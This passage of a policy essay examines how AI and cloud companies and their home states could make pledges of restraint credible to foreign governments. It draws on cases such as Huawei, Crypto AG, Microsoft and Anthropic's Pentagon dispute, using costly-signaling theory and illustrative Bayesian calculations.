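Exposure has a much larger effect, including on companies that were not involved. Suppose the ministry sees a 30 percent chance that its suppliers' home state has hidden arrangements with half its leading companies, and a 70 percent chance that it has them with one in twenty. Any given company then has about a 19 percent chance of having one. If the ministry picks a company at random and discovers an arrangement there, the first possibility becomes much more likely, and the estimate for every other company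 rises to about 41 percent. This happens even to companies that have done nothing wrong, and their denials will sound like those of the company that was caught. These figures are invented, and a real ministry should raise its estimate by less because news stories are not random samples.

Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018 and said he had known nothing of the CIA's role. After the CIA's ownership became public, the Swiss government held up his company's export permits, and in 2020 the company laid off most of its staff in Switzerland because of what earlier owners had done. That November, SRF reported that a second Swiss cipher company, Omnisec, had also sold manipulated devices. Customers who had begun to doubt the whole Swiss industry after the first exposure were therefore right about at least one more company, though they had been unfair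 to others.

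## How the cases compare and what would make a pledge costly enough

Foreign governments changed course in about half of the eight cases, and a company's promise was rarely the reason.

| Case | Promise | State's means of override | Did the state use it? | Who paid for the promise | Did foreign governments change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | To refuse to spy | Intelligence law and pressure outside it | No conclusive proof | Huawei, for the British inspection centre | Yes, several excluded it |
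| Schrems II | To protect European data or stop the transfers | Section 702 and cable tapping | Yes, routinely | Meta, with a fine for carrying on | Yes, the EU rejected Privacy Shield and later accepted new American limits |
| Microsoft | To contest any order to halt its European cloud | Sanctions and other emergency powers | Against named people, never against the whole cloud | Hardly anyone yet | Partly, since some buyers are leaving and most are staying |
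| Anthropic and the Pentagon | No mass surveillance of Americans, no autonomous killing | Supply chain risk designation, threat of the Defense Production Act | Yes, the designation | Anthropic, in lost business | Not visibly |
| Steel seizure | None to foreigners | Seizure | Yes, for eight weeks | Nobody | Not visibly |
| AI researchers | To refuse military work | Buying from other suppliers | Yes | Staff who resigned | Not visibly |
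| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Any, since the state bound itself to nothing | Not so far | Almost nobody yet | Not visibly |
| Crypto AG | Secure machines from a neutral country | Secret ownership by foreign intelligence services | Yes, for decades | The customers | Briefly, after press reports in the 1990s |

The governments that changed course were mostly reacting to a company's home state. Australia excluded Huawei because of what Beijing might order it to do, and the EU's top court ended Privacy Shield because of American surveillance law. Anthropic gave up far more for its two limits than Ren Zhengfei gave up for his vow to close Huawei, yet no foreign government is known to have changed a purchase or a rule in response. Timing may partly explain this, since the dispute is less than a year old and public contracts run for several years.

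Microsoft's customers behaved in much the same way. In July 2026 Ireland postponed a Microsoft contract worth about 1 billion euros during a debate about its dependence on American suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Ирландия приостановила тендер с Microsoft на €1 млрд* (2026), which relays a report in The Register. Microsoft had promised more than a year earlier to go to court, but this had not settled the debate. In November, Outlook and Teams had an outage while EU leaders were meeting in Dublin to discuss AI. President Macron, the French AI company Mistral and several lawmakers renewed their calls to rely less on American technology, as Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push*. The outage got more attention than most pledges do, although it was not evidence about Washington's intentions. Regulation has moved more slowly than the political debate. Europe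 began work on its own certification scheme for cloud services in 2020 and had still not adopted it in September 2026, according to Stan's *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October*.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands, according to Reiter (2025) in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the idea. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished this from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they fail to follow through, such as public anger at a broken promise. Sinking costs means taking an expensive step at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying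 their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two signals differ both in whether the sender bears the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on the sender's conduct. Combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities, so Quek added installment costs, which the sender will bear in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender bears now and can recover by keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

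| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | CSET's examples for AI | Example from the eight cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a breach costs anything | Public commitments to test models | Microsoft's contract clause |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities | Setting up Huawei's centre in Banbury |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, accounting for the use of chips | Running the Banbury centre every year |
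| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, keeping the promise recovers them | Investment in models that people can interpret | No clear example |

Anthropic's losses do not fit neatly into any of the four categories, because the American government imposed them as punishment for keeping a promise. Anthropic could have ended most of them by giving in, so each month it held out was new evidence of its sincerity. A single payment in February would not have provided that continuing evidence.

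Quek also tested how people react to the four signals. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory. Each participant learned of one kind of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
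| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three signals, a low cost did not raise credibility. A high cost did for sunk costs and tied hands, but not clearly for installment costs, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. Scores cannot be compared across rows, because a free threat scored anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the question described it.

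The participants were also judging threats of war, whereas ministries judge promises of restraint. But the weakness of cheap signals fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal shows the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. A company that offers one month's fees as a penalty for breach, when it could easily afford several years' worth, may invite that inference.

### What companies have paid so far

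CSET's case study of companies compared two releases from 2023. OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a "system card" describing the model's risks, which CSET considered a weak signal. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable, giving up revenue that it could not recover. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so bias towards OpenAI cannot explain the verdict.

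A delay is still ambiguous, because the company may not be ready to sell the product. In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology partners, so that they could find security flaws before attackers did. The restriction cost Anthropic sales, but it also advertised how powerful the model was, and by June the company was selling Fable 5 to everyone.

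Past sacrifices do not bind a company either. During its standoff with the Pentagon, Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge and said it would race its rivals instead of delaying risky models, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". That is harsh, since Anthropic was accepting heavy losses over two other limits in the same weeks, but a ministry that had treated the 2023 delay as a promise about 2026 would have been wrong. Sunk costs and installment costs show what a company wanted when it accepted them, but tied hands and reducible costs also give it a reason to keep wanting the same thing.

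### Why reassurance is harder than threats

Most of this theory grew out of crises in which states wanted to look willing to fight. A home state that wants to reassure foreign customers has the opposite problem, and Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that it is harder. A leader who means to fight loses nothing by staking a reputation on the threat, but a state that means no harm usually has to weaken itself against third parties to convince others.

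If the United States barred its agencies from collecting any European data under Section 702, it would lose intelligence about terrorists and Russian spies in Europe, even if it had never wanted European ministries' files. A government may therefore refuse such a ban without wanting those files, and one that does want them can give the same reason. So Roberto Viola's failure to obtain guarantees in Washington in the summer of 2026 is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it looks.

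Yoder's second obstacle is that power changes. A rising state behaves well while others can still punish it, so its conduct today is a poor guide to what it will do once they cannot. *Demonstrating Restraint* applies this to AI. Sums that look enormous now might look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer, and officials' aims can change when they gain new capabilities or lose an election. The paper also finds sunk costs nearly useless for showing restraint, because an aggressive state would pay them just as willingly. It has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained state does, since it can exploit the trust later.

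Observers also struggle to tell which interest motivates an action. Officials justified the June directive against Fable 5 by citing a gap in the model's safeguards, but a European could equally have read it as a rehearsal for cutting off an ally in a trade dispute. Yoder points out that a state with hostile aims will always attribute its conduct to the motive that worries others least, so officials would give a similar explanation in either case.

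### How far a pledge should move a ministry

In the earlier example of a pledge that the state endorses, a ministry's estimate rose only from 30 to 36 percent. A pledge that the state merely lets a company publish tells the ministry even less. Suppose the ministry again starts at 0.3, here for the chance that a supplier's home state is restrained and would leave the pledge alone. It would expect to see the pledge with a chance of 0.9 from a restrained state and 0.8 from an unrestrained one. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

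(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 = 0.33

Now suppose the pledge is one that an unrestrained state would rarely tolerate, perhaps because the company would hand foreign customers control that the state could not take back. The ministry would expect to see it with a chance of 0.6 from a restrained state and 0.1 from an unrestrained one:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

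All these numbers are invented. The second pledge is less common even from a restrained state, yet it raises the ministry's estimate much more, because only the ratio of the two chances matters. That ratio is 1.125 for the first pledge and 6 for the second. With a prior of 0.3, a pledge needs a ratio of about 2.3 to raise the estimate to 0.5 and 21 to raise it to 0.9. A ministry reading a pledge should therefore ask whether a state that meant to override the pledge would have let the company make it. Washington applauded the Accord and punished Anthropic for its two limits, and by this test the punishment is stronger evidence about the state than the applause.

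Six companies signed the Accord, but they signed one text at one ceremony, with one government's blessing. Their signatures together count for little more than a single pledge, so a ministry that started with an estimate of 0.30 should raise it only to about 0.33. Treating each signature as a separate pledge with a ratio of 1.125 would wrongly raise the estimate to 0.46.

Estimates also become outdated, much as the risk of a takeover builds up over time. If a restrained government has a one in ten chance each year of giving way to an unrestrained one, and the reverse never happens, a 0.72 probability that the government is restrained falls to 0.47 after four years.

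### Designs that cost money or go to court

The plainest way for a company to make a pledge costly is to give up a contract, as Google did over Project Maven and Anthropic did in 2026. Both acts are good evidence of the company's commitment but not of the state's, because the state bought from another supplier.

A company could also deposit money with a bank in the customer's country, which would pay the customer if the company cut off service or disclosed files. Microsoft already promises compensation if it discloses European customers' data in breach of EU law, but the customer would have to discover the disclosure and then claim the money. A deposit that pays out on proof of an interruption would avoid a lawsuit and any argument in an American court about the immunity that the Defense Production Act gives companies that obey it. Because the company would get the money back by keeping its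 promise, the deposit is a reducible cost, which worked even at a low level in Quek's experiment.

*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two problems with such deposits, for companies as well as states. If the deposit comes back on a fixed date, the sender can wait for it and then break the promise, so the bank should hold it until well after the contract ends. The amount is also hard to set, because a sum large enough to matter may be more than anyone will agree to. The more basic problem is that the home state loses nothing when the company forfeits even a well-designed deposit.

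Promises to litigate look better, because courts sometimes stop governments. Anthropic won an injunction within a month. RTTNews' *Microsoft pledges legal defiance and expansion to reassure Europe on cloud services* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, offered the company's clause to Europe in 2025 because customers "want more than words". It describes the clause as a duty to contest an order before complying with it. The commitment Microsoft published does not require it to contest first, so a ministry negotiating a contract should ask for that condition. But litigation fails against any order that is lawful and immediate, and Microsoft could not honestly accept the condition for sanctions, which normally apply while a lawsuit is pending.

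### Designs that make a breach visible

A warrant canary is a notice, published at regular intervals, that a company has received no secret orders. When an order arrives, the company stops publishing the notice, and customers can infer what happened. Apple's first transparency report, in November 2013, said that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. Its later reports omitted that sentence. Riseup, an American e-mail provider for activists, let its notice lapse in late 2016 and confirmed a few months later that it had received two sealed warrants. Both concerned ordinary crimes, extortion and ransomware, but many of its users had feared something worse.

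Riseup's canary worked, but users could not learn from it what had happened. The main weakness for a large provider is scale. Microsoft receives so many orders that a general notice would disappear once and never return. A separate notice for each ministry would stay informative, but removing one would alert the target to the order almost as plainly as a letter, and an American judge might well forbid that. American courts have not publicly settled whether the government can make a company keep publishing a notice that has become false. Australia banned one kind of canary in 2015 by making it a crime to reveal that a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records does or does not exist. A notice would also need to cover requests, because one that covered only "orders" would have stayed up after the NSA's 2026 request that AI companies pause their cryptography research.

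Auditors can look for breaches directly. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the 2024 American election, Brundage writes that outsiders should be able to believe that an AI developer's statements about risks and customers' use of its technology are complete and accurate. They should also be able to believe that if the developer began planning to harm others, visible signs would appear early enough for someone to act. He suggests neutral auditors who confirm a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, much as inspectors of nuclear sites and chemical factories already do to protect military and commercial secrets. He also proposes rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, modeled on those American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud.

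Auditors from several countries would be harder to mislead or pressure than auditors from one. A home state that wanted a false report would have to win over, say, British, Brazilian and Japanese inspectors, and if it shut them out, their governments would know. Microsoft has taken a small step in this direction by letting European partners oversee its engineers' access to customers' systems, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

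Auditors mostly fail because they see the wrong thing. Brundage warns that a laboratory could choose which model to show them, and the Banbury inspectors could not match the code they had read to the software in British networks. No foreign auditor will see how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified system. The home state can also restrict the audit, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked companies to keep new models from British testers. The British government at least learned something about the US government from that request, which it would not have done from a secret override.

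### Designs that move control abroad

Customers who hold their own encryption keys or run the software themselves depend much less on the company's willingness to resist its home government, and Microsoft gave them more ways to do so in October 2026. Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, describes new tools for managing encryption keys and working offline, and Stanciuc reports that customers can now run Microsoft's AI tools on their own hardware. DeepSeek provides the best evidence that this approach works, because its downloaded models keep running whatever Beijing decides.

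The home state can still prevent the transfer. The June directive required a license to export two of Anthropic's models, and Washington could impose the same requirement on model weights that have not yet left the country. Copies that have already left grow outdated without updates. Sharing weights also weakens a company's promise that its models will refuse dangerous requests. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training behind those refusals. A company that shared its strongest weights with thirty ministries to prove that it would never cut them off would be trusting all thirty to keep the safeguards in place and protect the weights from theft.

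*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that the state put its own assets at risk. The United States would house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its commitments. A sufficiently powerful and aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it broke its word. The host government also has powers of its own. Tech Times reported that the EU package of June 2026 would give Brussels emergency powers to override chipmakers' contracts. If an Indian ministry asked an American company to move its servers from Virginia to Frankfurt, it would be exchanging a possible American override for a possible European one.

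Tamper-evident hardware could protect prompts sent to hosted AI models, where ordinary encryption fails. In confidential computing, the chip processes data inside a sealed area and produces a cryptographic certificate identifying the software running there. Microsoft says its version keeps everyone out, including Microsoft. But in 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere extracted the secret keys behind such certificates from Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which outside hackers rarely have but a home state can demand from a provider on its territory.

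More ambitious chips would block certain kinds of computation, but engineers cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* say they may take several years to develop. The electronic locks on nuclear weapons stop an officer from firing without authorization, but not the government, which has the codes. Similarly, Washington could try to make the leading AI chip designers, which are American, sign an update that removes the restrictions.

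### A law against the override

Only a law imposes consequences on the home state itself for a breach. Such a law might forbid the government to cut off allied public bodies without six months' notice and a judge's approval, and let companies tell customers about government requests after a fixed delay. The closest existing example is Executive Order 14086. The European Commission accepted the order's limits on American surveillance after two rounds of company promises had failed in court.

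The order also shows the main weakness, which is that a state can undo its own rules. A statute lasts better because both houses of Congress must vote to repeal it, although a statute did not save Rebecca Slaughter's job. Governments also find exceptions. American law generally requires the president to tell Congress's intelligence committees about covert action in advance, but in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight senior members. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests closing such gaps to reassure rivals, reasoning that a promise is harder to break when more people must know about the breach. Congress could apply the same idea by requiring agencies to tell its committees about every informal request they make to an AI company.

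A government might pass the law while intending to ignore it, so someone outside the government must be able to enforce it. The company could do this if the law protected it from retaliation, or the foreign customer could if the law let it sue.

### The trouble with speaking for a state

A company that defies its government gives good evidence about itself, but for the same reason it cannot speak for that government. Foreigners could see that Anthropic's two limits were not American policy, because the president was attacking them. A company close to its government may know what officials intend, but foreigners then have less reason to believe what it says about its own conduct. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, says that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between state, military and private sector and treats Chinese AI systems as instruments of political control.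 A reader who accepts this has no reason to rely on DeepSeek's privacy policy.

Companies cannot fully choose where they stand on this scale. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Yet DeepMind was a London laboratory, and the company that owned it would soon leave a Pentagon program under pressure from its staff.

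Closeness to the state also adds less credibility than it seems to. It may give a company better information about the state's plans, but it does not penalize the state if the company's account turns out to be false. If Ren had announced with Beijing's blessing that China would never ask Huawei for customer data, foreign ministries would have learned about as much as they did when Premier Li Keqiang said that China would never ask its companies to spy, because the announcement would still have been cheap talk by the government.

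CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* calls the joining of public and private messages a potentially powerful source of costly signals. The Accord joined them but remained weak because neither side put much at stake. Joining them helps when the company and the state each bind themselves, because each can reduce a doubt that the other cannot. If the company's sincerity (W) is 0.6, the state's chance of demanding a breach (D) is 0.4, and the company's chance of holding out (R) is 0.2, the formula from the first section gives the pledge a 0.41 chance of holding. A costly company pledge that raises W to 0.9 lifts this to 0.61, and a state law that cuts D to 0.1 lifts it to 0.55. Both together lift it to 0.83, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

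The two commitments work best in separate documents. If officials help to write the company's pledge, as they did with the Accord, foreigners will wonder whose promise it is. Congress could instead protect a company's right to refuse certain demands without endorsing any particular refusal. Washington would show its own restraint by tolerating the company's refusals, and the company would keep the independence that makes it believable. The law would also answer the objection that unelected executives were overruling accountable officials, because Congress would have voted to protect the right to refuse.

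The Data Privacy Framework, which combines company certifications with a separate executive order, comes closest to such a pair. It covers only personal data, so it does not address a cutoff of service like the one in June 2026. But it has lasted into the term of a president who revoked many of his predecessor's other orders, probably because ending it would put thousands of American companies' data transfers at risk.

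This suggests that how much a state loses by breaking a promise depends partly on whom it made the promise to. Yoder argues that allies can punish a state for reneging only if their business or support matters to it and they could credibly take it elsewhere. Ireland's postponed contract and France's certificate for cloud providers may therefore do more than protect Irish and French data, since they give Washington more to lose from an override. The EU could threaten to halt data transfers worth a great deal to American business, and Washington opened its new review court to complaints from EU residents first, then from Britain and Switzerland. As far as the public record shows, people in Kenya or Indonesia, whose governments had much less to withhold, have no such court to turn to.
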